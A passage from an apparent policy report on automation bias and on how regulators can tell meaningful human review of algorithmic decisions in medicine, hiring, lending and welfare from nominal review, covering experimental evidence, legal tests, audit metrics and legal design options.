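| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced reviewers caught more of the mistakes, but still missed too many. The exact figures won't apply in a hospital, because the researchers made up the suggestions and a hospital would be unlikely to keep a product that was wrong in 12 out of 40 cases.

A machine's mistakes can mislead even people who have had training in AI. NEJM Clinician describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases with the option of consulting ChatGPT, and about 70% used it. The researchers had planted serious errors in the answers that one group received, and that group scored significantly lower. Because all the physicians had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the course helped.

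Some people are much harder to mislead. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found automation bias rates of 9.0% among the general public and 3.9% among cadets at West Point, the US military academy. These rates come from a different kind of task, so they don't contradict the radiology results.

Researchers also differ in what they count. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, describes a strict measure that counts only cases in which someone reaches the right answer alone and then abandons it for the machine's wrong one. This isolates the machine's influence well, but a reviewer at the end of a vendor pipeline usually sees the recommendation first and so has no earlier answer to abandon.

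### Why willing reviewers miss them

Suppose an insurer's software is right in 99 cases out of 100. A physician who reviews 50 cases a day would see about one mistake every two days. In the other cases, careful reading leads to the same answer as clicking "agree", so it's hard to stay alert. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's field experiment on recruiters, described in HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, suggests that good AI can make people less attentive.

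Reviewers may also lose skill. Breakthrough Journal's *When the Machine Is Usually Right* gives the example of a hiring manager who reads fewer and fewer applications and becomes less sure what a strong candidate looks like. That is an argument rather than a measurement, but Medical Economics reports that researchers have documented a loss of skill among endoscopists who used AI during colonoscopies.

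Tiredness probably makes this worse. The registration of the 44-physician trial, on a site run by Veeva, lists fatigue during long shifts and reduced vigilance among the suspected causes. Earlier findings on time pressure are mixed, according to *Stuck on Suggestions*, perhaps because its effect depends on the task. One second is too little time to read anything, but extending a review from five minutes to ten may do little if the reviewer lacks the right records.

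Effort alone can't make up for missing information. People defer more to a machine the harder its answer is to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. Physicians who have to write a paragraph whenever they disagree with the machine also face extra effort.

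Disagreeing can also cost the reviewer money. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had people act as lenders, using an AI that predicted who would default. When explanations showed that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to override its recommendation, even though it was the most profitable one. But participants whose bonuses depended on repayment asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations, apparently because they preferred not to know whether the AI was discriminating.

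### When the software gives reasons

An experiment led from Harvard Business School suggests that written reasons, which many vendors sell as a safeguard, can make an AI's recommendations harder to check. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 evaluators screen 48 real entries to a competition for projects with a social purpose. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

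Over 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to side with its recommendation, especially when the AI recommended rejecting an entry. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), an earlier working paper on the experiment, reported that evaluators with AI rejected entries 9 percentage points more often. On subjective criteria, where there is least to check, rationales raised agreement with the AI by 12 points.

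The 2025 conference paper found that both groups with AI made better decisions than people working alone, and that rationales didn't improve decisions further. In the 2026 version, only the bare recommendations improved decisions, according to *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), which cites it. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the new version as finding that rationales suppress "productive overrides", in which a person rightly rejects bad advice. The researchers judged decisions against those of an independent expert panel. Experts can also be wrong about early inventions, so the experiment is stronger evidence that rationales persuade people than that they mislead them.

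In a large experiment on classification tasks, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich and Dhooghe, 2026) found that rationales made people rely more on the AI whether it was right or wrong. Accuracy barely changed, however persuasive the rationales were.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a clear exception with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI alone answered 60% of them correctly. People who saw only its answers got 48.5% right, but people who also read its explanations got 72.5%. Those who read the explanations agreed with 89.2% of the AI's correct answers and corrected 47.5% of its mistakes.

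A logic question contains everything needed to check the explanation, so a reader can find a bad step. This fits earlier research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which found that explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the machine's answer was easier than solving the problem alone. Medical explanations often can't be checked this way. If a program writes that a patient has "no documented need for skilled care", the physician has to go through the records to check that claim.

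### Biased advice in hiring and lending

Discrimination is harder to catch than a wrong diagnosis because each decision can look reasonable. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened applicants for 16 occupations across 1,526 scenarios. In each one, they had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. The researchers matched the white and non-white candidates for quality and told participants which candidates a simulated AI recommended.

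People chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. When the AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, up to 90% of the time, whether its bias matched common stereotypes or reversed them. Experience in hiring made no difference. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand raised the selection of candidates who didn't fit the stereotype by 13%.

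Since the candidates were equally good, following the AI's advice was a reasonable way to break a tie. Each participant saw only four scenarios, too few to establish that the AI consistently broke ties in the same direction. A recruiter who handles one vacancy at a time has the same difficulty, but an analyst with a thousand decisions could find the pattern quickly.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested professionals instead, and warned them about the bias. Their 2023 paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describes an experiment with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had already done a set of sums or decided how much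 borrowed money to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well.

One group decided without AI help. A second saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw grades from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were just as likely to follow the generic AI, which discriminated, as the fair one. Those who worked alone tended to favour women. The fair AI removed that tendency, and the generic AI turned it into a preference for men. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

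The reviewers often overrode the AI. Even when one applicant's grade was well above the other's, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the AI. The researchers call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. Their overrides partly reflected their own preferences, and the AI's bias still affected their choices. Frequent overrides are therefore poor evidence that a reviewer is correcting a machine's errors.

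In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 of the professionals said they represented their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines, even where these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

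### Ben Green's critique

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reached a similar conclusion before most of these experiments. Green surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about two disputed kinds of American risk assessment, used in criminal justice and child welfare. Some policies, such as the GDPR, restrict solely automated decisions. Canada requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system. Washington State lets agencies use facial recognition in certain high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review".

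Green finds two flaws in these policies. First, they assume that people can oversee algorithms, but most research suggests that people can't do so reliably. Second, they therefore legitimise bad tools. Instead of defending an inaccurate or unfair algorithm, an agency can say that a person makes the final decision, and when something goes wrong, the agency and its vendor can blame that person. The law thereby helps create what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Green would instead require agencies to justify an algorithm publicly, with evidence that the oversight works, before adopting it.

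Later evidence supports the first claim. Experienced radiologists, trained physicians and forewarned bankers all did badly at catching the machine's mistakes. But unreliable review can still be useful. The LSAT participants missed more than half of the AI's mistakes and still did better than the AI alone.

The claim about legitimacy is harder to test, because researchers would have to show that agencies adopt worse tools, or keep them longer, when a law lets them point to a human reviewer. Experiments on reviewers can't show that. Court cases against private companies offer mixed evidence. Dutch appeal judges gave little weight to Uber's human sign-off, and a Californian judge was unpersuaded by Cigna's at an early stage of the case, but CoreLogic benefited from its "verify" message. A nominal reviewer seems to protect a company until someone obtains its internal records, which most people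 never do.

### The case for removing the reviewer

Some of the same evidence supports letting algorithms make government decisions alone, which Green opposes. People are biased too, as the Commission's experiment showed, and they disagree with each other and with themselves. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which physicians working with AI did no better than the AI alone. It also reports that algorithm aversion appears in roughly 75% of relevant studies and is strongest among highly trained experts. In-Mind's psychology article *Human oversight of AI* adds that involving a person tends to lower accuracy where AI exceeds human expertise.

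When the software is rarely wrong, even a competent reviewer can add more errors than they remove. For example, a reviewer might catch 80% of the software's mistakes, far more than most people in the experiments did, but also wrongly override 3% of its correct recommendations, which are much more numerous.

| Software's mistakes in 1,000 cases (invented) | Caught by the reviewer | Added by the reviewer | Mistakes after review |
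|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 30 | 32 |
| 50 | 40 | 29 | 39 |
| 200 | 160 | 24 | 64 |

Review reduces mistakes only when *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*, where *e* is the software's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors the reviewer catches, and *f* is the share of correct results the reviewer wrongly changes. Here, review helps only if the software is wrong in more than about 3.6% of cases. As software improves, its error rate can fall below that level, and the same reviewer then introduces more mistakes than they catch.

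This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, but they often aren't. Under the Medicare Advantage rule, a clinician has to review only the denials. A wrong override then makes the plan pay for care the patient didn't need, while a missed mistake leaves a patient without care. If a missed mistake is ten times as bad, the ten in the top row of the table have a weight of 100 without review. With review, two missed mistakes and 30 needless payments have a weight of 50, so the reviewer is worth having.

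A second program could do the checking instead, reading every file in full without getting tired. If each program misses one mistake in ten, and their errors are independent, only one in a hundred will get past both. But if both read the same summary of the woman's hip operation, and the summary omits the therapist's note about the stairs, the second program can't catch a mistake caused by that omission.

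AI systems can also defer to each other. *Trusting the Tool* found that AI models auditing code for security flaws trusted another tool's findings unevenly. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), a pilot study, gave AI agents false findings about medical images and found that how much they deferred depended on the findings' supposed source. A human reviewer doesn't guarantee independence either. People fail to allow for the overlap between their own information and the AI's, according to an interview with the researcher Alex Moehring published by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. When a doctor and a program agree after reading the same scan, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Moehring suggests training AI to focus on information the human isn't already using.

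The case for replacing reviewers is strongest where the right answer can be checked later, such as whether a borrower's payment arrived. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) sets out a way to compare a person alone, a person with AI and AI alone on real cases, by randomizing whether reviewers see the AI's recommendation. Even then, some outcomes remain unknown, such as whether applicants a lender refused would have repaid.

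Where people disagree about values, there may be no right answer to measure against. If a program judges whether an old conviction should disqualify a tenant, it can be shown to match the opinions of whoever labelled its training data more closely than a landlord does, but not to be more accurate. *Innovating with Generative AI* makes this point about models that inherit the biases of evaluation panels because they were trained on the panels' past decisions. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study with a large Canadian child welfare agency, language models could trace themes through a family's case but couldn't correctly identify which notes were relevant to the family's goals, especially in complex cases, because that took a social worker's discretion. Better models may well narrow the gap, but someone still has to decide what counts as progress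 for the family.

A right to be heard doesn't depend on accuracy. Green cites research in which people found being evaluated by an algorithm dehumanising. Someone who has lost a job or an account may want to explain the circumstances to a person who can make an exception, even if the software was probably right. That is a good reason to keep human review, but a poor defence of nominal review, in which the reviewer never reads the explanation.

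### Where human review helped

Human review has improved results when reviewers could stop the work. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) compared ways of producing social science research with AI across 280 runs. Three experts judged every result without knowing which method had produced it, and human checkpoints made the research more reliable. The experiment counted it as a success when the researcher in charge spotted a flaw and refused to approve a study. Counting refusals this way makes sense for research, where an abandoned study does little harm, but an insurer's reviewer who stops a doubtful case leaves a patient waiting.

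Reviewers also seem to stay more independent when they have their own source of information. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in which some doctors had a chatbot's help with consultations. Their clinical notes were almost indistinguishable from those of doctors without it, so there was no sign that they had copied its assessments. The doctors saw patients themselves, which a medical director at an insurance company doesn't do. The comparison of notes also didn't test whether they would have caught a serious mistake.

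The evidence on benefits concerns whether machines help caseworkers, rather than how often caseworkers catch machines' mistakes. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a study of access to SNAP, the American food assistance programme, cites a randomised trial in which chatbots helped caseworkers answer factual questions, as long as the chatbots were accurate.

Reviewers who can't meet the person can still form their own view before they see the machine's recommendation. Asking them to do so reduces over-reliance on the machine, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*. A physician then has an answer to compare with the software's, and a reason to look again if the two differ. But this requires reading every file in full, an expense that many organisations bought the software to avoid.

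## How can a regulator tell real review from nominal review?

Researchers can test reviewers by planting mistakes, but a regulator usually has to start with a company's records and the company's own account of them. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has found that such accounts can be unreliable. Its *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs and only 2% reported no oversight. The ICO then looked at how employers use recruitment software. Its *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers said the software only supported their managers' decisions, but the evidence they produced indicated that it was making decisions with no meaningful human involvement.

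### Four legal tests

Since February 5, 2026, the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has treated a decision as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement". The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of software to evaluate a person's traits or behaviour. Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, declaring that particular kinds of involvement, such as signing off cases in batches, do or don't count.

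The Act also lets organisations automate most significant decisions if they offer safeguards, including human intervention on request. The tighter restrictions now apply mainly to sensitive data. Public bodies therefore have less reason to involve a person before a decision is made, as the law firm Shoosmiths explains in *Humans in the lead* (2026).

The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), proposes five criteria for meaningful human involvement. The reviewer should assess the decision while it can still change, be able to influence the result, have the authority to alter it, be trained to understand the system's limits and risks, and take the relevant data into account. These criteria apply to every decision. Spot checks don't meet them, because unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. Having an expert study samples, as Griffin and Stallman recommend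 for social media, would therefore fall short.

According to Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), the ICO had planned to publish the final guidance in summer 2026 and, in 2027, a code of practice that courts must take into account. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming on November 13.

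Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, pays more attention to the reviewer's working conditions. Its *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* recommends checking whether anyone limits how many decisions a reviewer may dispute, or penalises reviewers for disputing them. It also gives the example of a reviewer who must check 100 reports of 100 pages each every day. The reviewer would have to read about 21 pages a minute for eight hours, so the review could not be real however much skill or authority they had.

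California's definition requires the reviewer to know how to interpret the software's output, to "review and analyze" it along with any other relevant information, and to have the authority to change the decision based on that analysis, according to Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits*. A business that meets all three requirements falls outside the state's rules on automated decisions. Businesses covered by the rules must comply from January 1, 2027, according to Foley & Lardner's *California Privacy Protection Agency Approves Draft Regulations After Over a Year*.

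The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the company that builds a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. Under Article 14, the builder must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article generally requires a person to examine each decision.

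Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for police, migration, border control and asylum work. The second check adds little if it isn't independent, for example when the second person can see that the first has already confirmed the match.

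The July 2026 amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

| Test | Information | Skill | Authority | Time | Actual use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, ICO draft guidance | The data and factors behind the decision | Training and qualifications to understand the system | Discretion to alter the decision | Before the decision takes effect; no minimum | Must review every decision |
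| Spain, AEPD criteria | Data on the person, the model and the context, plus anything else the reviewer needs | Ability to evaluate this type of decision | Power to change the result, free from pressure | Enough for each decision | Continuing checks on the reviewer's diligence |
| California regulations | The output and any other relevant information | Knows how to interpret and use the output | Can make or change the decision | Nothing stated | Must review and analyse the information |
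| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Output that people can interpret | Competence and training | Can override or stop the system | Nothing stated | No general duty to examine each case; two people must verify biometric matches |

A company can document its reviewers' information, skill and authority with screenshots, training certificates and job descriptions. An Austrian court recently relied on a broader set of controls when it decided whether a system was solely automated. According to Shoosmiths, the controls included training advisers to make independent assessments, keeping records, discussing results with the people affected and offering independent review. These controls are sensible, but Edelman's theory gives a reason to be wary when judges treat a company's procedures as evidence of what its staff do.

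In one of the ICO's recruitment examples, a hiring manager can see every candidate's answers and a score of red, amber or green. The manager was told in training to review all the scores and has the power to progress anyone. In practice, the manager reads the green applications but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated. On paper, this manager has the information, skill and authority to review every candidate properly, so a regulator could find the problem only by looking at what the manager did.

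### What an override rate hides

A regulator can check how often reviewers override the system. A rate near zero is a warning sign, since the ICO has long advised that reviewers should not "routinely" apply a system's recommendation, as Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) notes. A high rate can also be a warning sign. The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns that a system needing frequent human correction isn't fit for use.

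Even a rate in between is hard to interpret, because it depends on the same three quantities that determine whether review reduces mistakes: the machine's error rate (*e*), the share of errors caught (*c*) and the share of correct results wrongly changed (*f*). The formula is:

override rate = *e*·*c* + (1 − *e*)·*f*

A regulator who knows only the left side can't work out the three unknowns on the right. The reviewers in the table all have an override rate of 2%.

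| Reviewer, 1,000 cases each (invented) | Machine's errors | Errors caught | Correct results wrongly changed | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches a fifth of the errors | 100 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Catches every error | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Catches nothing and changes correct results | 100 | 0 | 20 | 120 |

The override rate is also easy to manipulate. If a regulator expected at least 5%, an insurer's reviewers could change a recommended stay from 12 days to 13 in every twentieth case. A vendor could count a corrected diagnosis code as an override, or leave obvious mistakes in its software's output for reviewers to fix.

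Comparisons within one company are more useful. If software assigns cases to reviewers at random, each reviewer should see roughly the same rate of wrong recommendations over time. When one physician overrides 6% of recommendations and a colleague overrides 0.1%, the difference comes from the physicians, and at least one of them needs scrutiny. A regulator could also compare busy and quiet days. If the override rate falls from 4% to 1% whenever the queue doubles, and the mix of cases hasn't changed, reviewers are probably reading less of each case.

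### Time, workload and appeals

Where the law requires someone to consider a patient's history, very short review times are strong evidence of nominal review. Cigna's PxDx denials allegedly took an average of 1.2 seconds each, which is too short to open a file. Longer times are weaker evidence of real review, because a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it, and a vendor can disable the "agree" button for the first two minutes.

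An average review time can hide cases that got no real review. Suppose a physician closes 900 cases in one second each and spends ten minutes on each of another 100. The average is about a minute, although nine in ten patients got no real review. A regulator should therefore ask for the time spent on every case, the number of pages in the file, and which pages the reviewer opened. Some cases, such as a request with a missing test result, take only seconds, so the regulator should consider the type of case when judging the times.

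Workload is harder to fake because it can be calculated from payroll and attendance records, which a company also needs for other purposes. A regulator can divide the hours worked by the number of cases to get the most time reviewers could have spent on each case, on average. The EDPS recommends a maximum workload for each shift, and no other tasks while someone is overseeing a system. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit advice, also calls for manageable caseloads. A company could evade a limit by counting supervisors as reviewers, or by counting a batch of 50 claims as one case.

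The overturn rate reflects a second opinion, but only on the decisions people contest. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), another part of the draft guidance, advises organisations to monitor the results of these reviews, because frequent reversals may point to faults in the automated system. A company can lower its rate by making appeals harder to file, rejecting some as invalid, or recording a reversal as a new request with new evidence. It can raise the rate by granting every appeal, which costs little if few people appeal. Neither changes the review given to people who never appeal.

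The ICO also suggests logging overrides and the reasons for them. But a language model can write those reasons, just as it can write a platform's replies to complaints.

### Planting cases with known answers

A seeded test case avoids much of this difficulty because the tester already knows the right answer. The EDPS recommends regularly introducing anomalies as tests and recording how accurately and quickly reviewers respond, provided the tests don't harm anyone or make the reviewers' work worse. The ICO lists a similar option, "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information, to make sure reviewers' input is meaningful.

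An insurer could test its reviewers with the closed file of a patient like the woman with the repaired hip. It would change her personal details, keep the therapist's note about the stairs, and add a recommendation to stop paying after 12 days. Independent physicians would first confirm that the patient needed a longer stay. The insurer would then put the file in the ordinary queue, and reviewers would pass only if they extended the stay instead of clicking "agree". The insurer would have to stop the resulting letter from going out.

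If reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted errors, the best estimate of *c* is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 71 to 87%. Catching 16 of 20 would give the same estimate, but with an interval of about 58 to 92%. Catching 320 of 400 would narrow it to about 76 to 84%. A physician who reviews 50 cases a day, 1% of them planted, would need 200 working days to see 100 planted cases. A team of 20 would need ten days, so a regulator can judge a vendor's workforce much sooner than it can judge any one reviewer.

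The result also makes the override rate useful. Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the machine's error rate:

*e* = (override rate − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

Suppose a company handles 100,000 cases a month, its reviewers override 2% of the software's recommendations, and every override is correct. If the reviewers catch 80% of planted errors, the software makes about 2,500 mistakes a month and the reviewers miss about 500 of them, with a confidence interval of roughly 300 to 800. If they catch only 20%, the same override rate means the software makes about 10,000 mistakes and the reviewers miss about 8,000.

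This calculation assumes that reviewers never change correct results (*f* = 0), so testers should check that assumption by planting correct recommendations too. If reviewers who catch 80% of errors also change 1% of correct results, the estimate of missed errors falls from 500 to about 250. This test also identifies a reviewer who rejects everything, who would otherwise get a perfect score.

The estimates depend on the quality of the planted cases. A vendor that writes its own tests can make them easy, send them to its best reviewers or warn staff that they are coming. Reviewers may also learn to spot the fakes, for instance if the invented patients have no earlier claims. An independent tester would need to use realistic files, retire them after use and keep the list secret from the vendor and its client, since both want a good score.

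### What airports learned

Airports have tested baggage screeners in this way for more than two decades, with a technique called threat image projection. Software in the X-ray machine inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. It then reveals the test and shows whether the screener caught the object. The tests give supervisors a detection rate and give screeners practice at finding objects they would otherwise rarely see.

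Planting errors for reviewers to catch matters because people are bad at finding rare things. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in a simulated baggage screening task. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Errors are similarly rare for reviewers whose software is right 99 times in 100, so planted errors might help keep them alert as well as measure how alert they are.

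*Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) recommends combining a large number of results for each screener, using a large, representative library of threats, and adjusting for the difficulty of each image, since a gun is harder to recognise from an odd angle or in a cluttered bag. An insurer would have the same problem if it compared a physician who was given an obvious planted error with one who had to find a single sentence in 200 pages.

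Projected images also test only the person at the screen. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Such tests cover the whole checkpoint, including the metal detectors and the searches by hand. A regulator could test a vendor pipeline in the same way by having a cooperating hospital submit a test request at intake. This could reveal that software dropped the therapist's note before the physician opened the case, which a complete file planted in the physician's queue would miss.

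Missing a bomb in a suitcase is also a clearer mistake than wrongly deciding medical necessity. Planted cases work best where independent experts agree on the answer, so they are poorly suited to borderline cases, where judgment matters most. For those, a regulator could have a panel re-decide a random sample of closed cases without seeing the original decisions. The EDPS suggests sampling perhaps 10% of decision logs, including both positive and negative results. Sampling only refusals would miss the software's wrongful approvals and make it hard to tell whether reviewers treat approvals and refusals differently.

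### Who should keep the logs?

Most of these checks depend on detailed logs, which the vendor that runs the software usually holds. Arnold & Porter point out that under UK data protection law, a client that buys a tool remains legally responsible. But the client may receive only a monthly summary of case numbers and turnaround times. The ICO expects organisations that outsource human review to check that it happens at the right stage and as they directed. In *AdTech 3.0*, which concerns online advertising, the regulator also calls for evidence of suppliers' controls, not just contractual assurances.

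The AI Act will require builders and users of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, but only logs under their control. An employer whose vendor hosts the whole system may therefore have no logs to keep.

There are good reasons to leave the full logs with the vendor. It understands the data and already has to secure them, and copying millions of medical files to a government agency would create another target for hackers. Reviewers may also object to a regulator storing a second-by-second record of their working day. But a vendor whose contract depends on the logs has a motive to edit them, lose them or define "opened the file" loosely.

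One compromise is for the vendor to store the files while its client receives a copy of each log entry as the system creates it. The vendor would also send the regulator a daily cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the log that no longer matches if anyone changes an entry. The regulator could request a sample months later and check that nobody had altered it, without having stored any patient's records. The regulator would still need planted cases, because the fingerprint can't show whether an entry was true when it was recorded.

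Regulators will probably need software to analyse this much data. apd.cat's *The AEPD warns in Madrid that AI demands more human control* reports that Lorenzo Cotino, the AEPD's president, has argued that people will have to automate much of the supervision of AI because it already exceeds human capabilities. A program could search 300,000 denials for files closed within a second, batches with the same timestamp and reasons repeated word for word. Inspectors would still have to open the files it flagged. They would also have to open a random sample of the rest, because a vendor that knew the search criteria could avoid all three patterns.

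## Which legal designs keep human review real?

Logs and planted test cases can expose nominal review only after it has happened. Lawmakers can also discourage it by changing how reviewers are paid, what happens if nobody reads a file, or who hears the appeal. Companies can comply with most such rules on paper, so a design's effectiveness depends on how hard it is to fake compliance.

### Defining the reviewer's job

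*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a mistake it calls the MABA-MABA trap, after "men are better at, machines are better at". Lawmakers notice that software does something badly, add a person who does it well, and expect the pair to have the strengths of both. In practice, the pair has weaknesses of its own, such as automation bias and clumsy handovers between machine and person.

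Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to state what the human reviewer is there to do, consider the setting, and regulate the whole system instead of just the reviewer. The reviewer's role determines what they need. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who explains a decision must be able to see how the software reached it but needn't be able to change it. A person who is there only to take the blame needs neither ability. If lawmakers won't choose a role, the scholars would have companies declare one. Companies that defend their answer well could receive lighter supervision, and those that answer falsely could be fined.

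US rules for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices offer existing models. Companies that design automatic braking systems for trains must allow for an operator's limited memory and attention, and the system must tell the operator why it acted. Companies must also record their assumptions about human performance so that someone can later compare them with experience. Under a similar rule, an insurer might have to state that its physicians catch 80% of wrong recommendations at 50 cases a day, and then check that figure against their actual performance.

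These models may not transfer easily. Expert agencies regulate industries such as rail and nuclear power heavily because failures kill people, and train crashes are easier to count than unfair decisions. The nuclear regulator's guidelines on displays, alarms and workstations are 563 pages long, and few legislators would want rules that detailed for credit disputes.

### Pay and caseloads

Outcome-neutral pay means that reviewers and the vendors that employ them earn the same whether they approve or refuse. This removes a reason to refuse doubtful cases. Chan's experiment with lenders' bonuses is decent evidence that money influences reviewers' decisions. Medicare pays its regional contractors roughly this way, but not WISeR's vendors.

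But paying reviewers the same whether they approve or refuse doesn't make them careful. A flat fee per case still encourages them to rush, and an hourly fee encourages them to take longer than they need. Even when fees are neutral, reviewers will soon learn that an insurer wants refusals if it renews its contracts with whichever vendors refuse most often. The rule therefore has to cover renewals and bonuses as well as fees.

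A caseload limit addresses the time pressure that remains under a flat fee. A limit of 40 cases per eight-hour day gives a reviewer an average of at least 12 minutes per case. At 12 minutes per case, an insurer that expects to refuse 20,000 requests a month would need about 29 reviewers working 140 hours each. The evidence for limits is strongest where reviewers are extremely rushed, as alleged at Cigna, and mixed where time pressure is milder. Crootof and colleagues add that when an operator fails, the organisation that set the workload has often contributed to the failure.

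Cases vary too much for one daily limit to suit them all. A limit that is right for missing test results is far too loose for disputed stays in a nursing facility, and a strict limit lengthens the queue whenever requests rise. A limit also gives reviewers time for each case but doesn't ensure that they use it. A reviewer limited to 40 cases a day could close them all before ten o'clock and spend the rest of the day on other work for the vendor.

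### Software approvals and missed deadlines

Medicare Advantage and WISeR let software approve a request but require a clinician to review a denial based on medical necessity. This focuses reviewers' time on cases where a mistake would leave someone without care, and the Texas WISeR figures suggest those reviewers can affect the outcome.

The rule suits decisions with one main person to protect. It works less well in hiring, where approving one applicant lowers the chances of the others, or in content moderation, where leaving a threatening post online harms the person it threatens. Even in medicine, easy approval may lead to payment for a useless or risky treatment. The duty to review denials becomes a formality if clinicians treat "not approved" as "denied", or if a company raises the approval threshold until reviewers have more cases than they can read. Lawmakers could require companies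 to report every change to the threshold and how many extra cases it sent to reviewers.

A default in the person's favour deals with reviews that happen late or not at all. Under such a rule, an insurer must pay, a credit bureau must delete the item, or a platform must restore the post unless a qualified person examines the case by a deadline. The organisation therefore loses something by delaying. The credit bureaus' duty to delete unverified items is only a partial example, since furnishers can avoid deletion by returning a code. A default must also take effect without the losing party's cooperation, unlike the default decisions of Appeals Centre Europe.

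If requests are approved by default when reviewers miss a deadline, a flood of them could bring back a violent video or approve a harmful operation just because staff couldn't keep up. Such defaults therefore fit best where someone can undo the result. A deadline may also encourage hasty refusals, since a one-second denial meets it as well as a careful one. To prevent this, the law could disregard a refusal unless the reviewer identifies the facts in the file that justify it. A language model could supply those facts too, so someone would still have to test the reviewers.

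### Duties on the vendor

When a vendor and its client share a decision, each can blame the other, as CoreLogic and WinnResidential did in the tenant-screening case. A law can make this harder by giving the vendor its own duties, such as showing reviewers the full record and properly staffing any review it sells, without releasing the client from its duties.

*Humans Outside the Loop*, a law article on liability for AI, argues that contractual limits on liability distance the makers of AI from the harm it causes and make injured people less likely to be compensated. It proposes shifting liability from the people in the loop to those outside it. Crootof and colleagues found a similar gap in responsibility in the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act. Developers would design the oversight and users would follow the instructions, but nobody was responsible for the combination. The final Act partly fills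 this gap by requiring users to give reviewers training and authority.

A vendor can fairly object, as SCHUFA could, that it doesn't control its customers, so a duty to prevent nominal review would need to give the vendor a right to inspect how customers use its product. Vendors could respond to such a duty by adding an on-screen warning, like CrimSAFE's "verify" message, and writing contracts that make the client pay any damages. Banning those clauses would strengthen the duty, though vendors would probably raise their prices.

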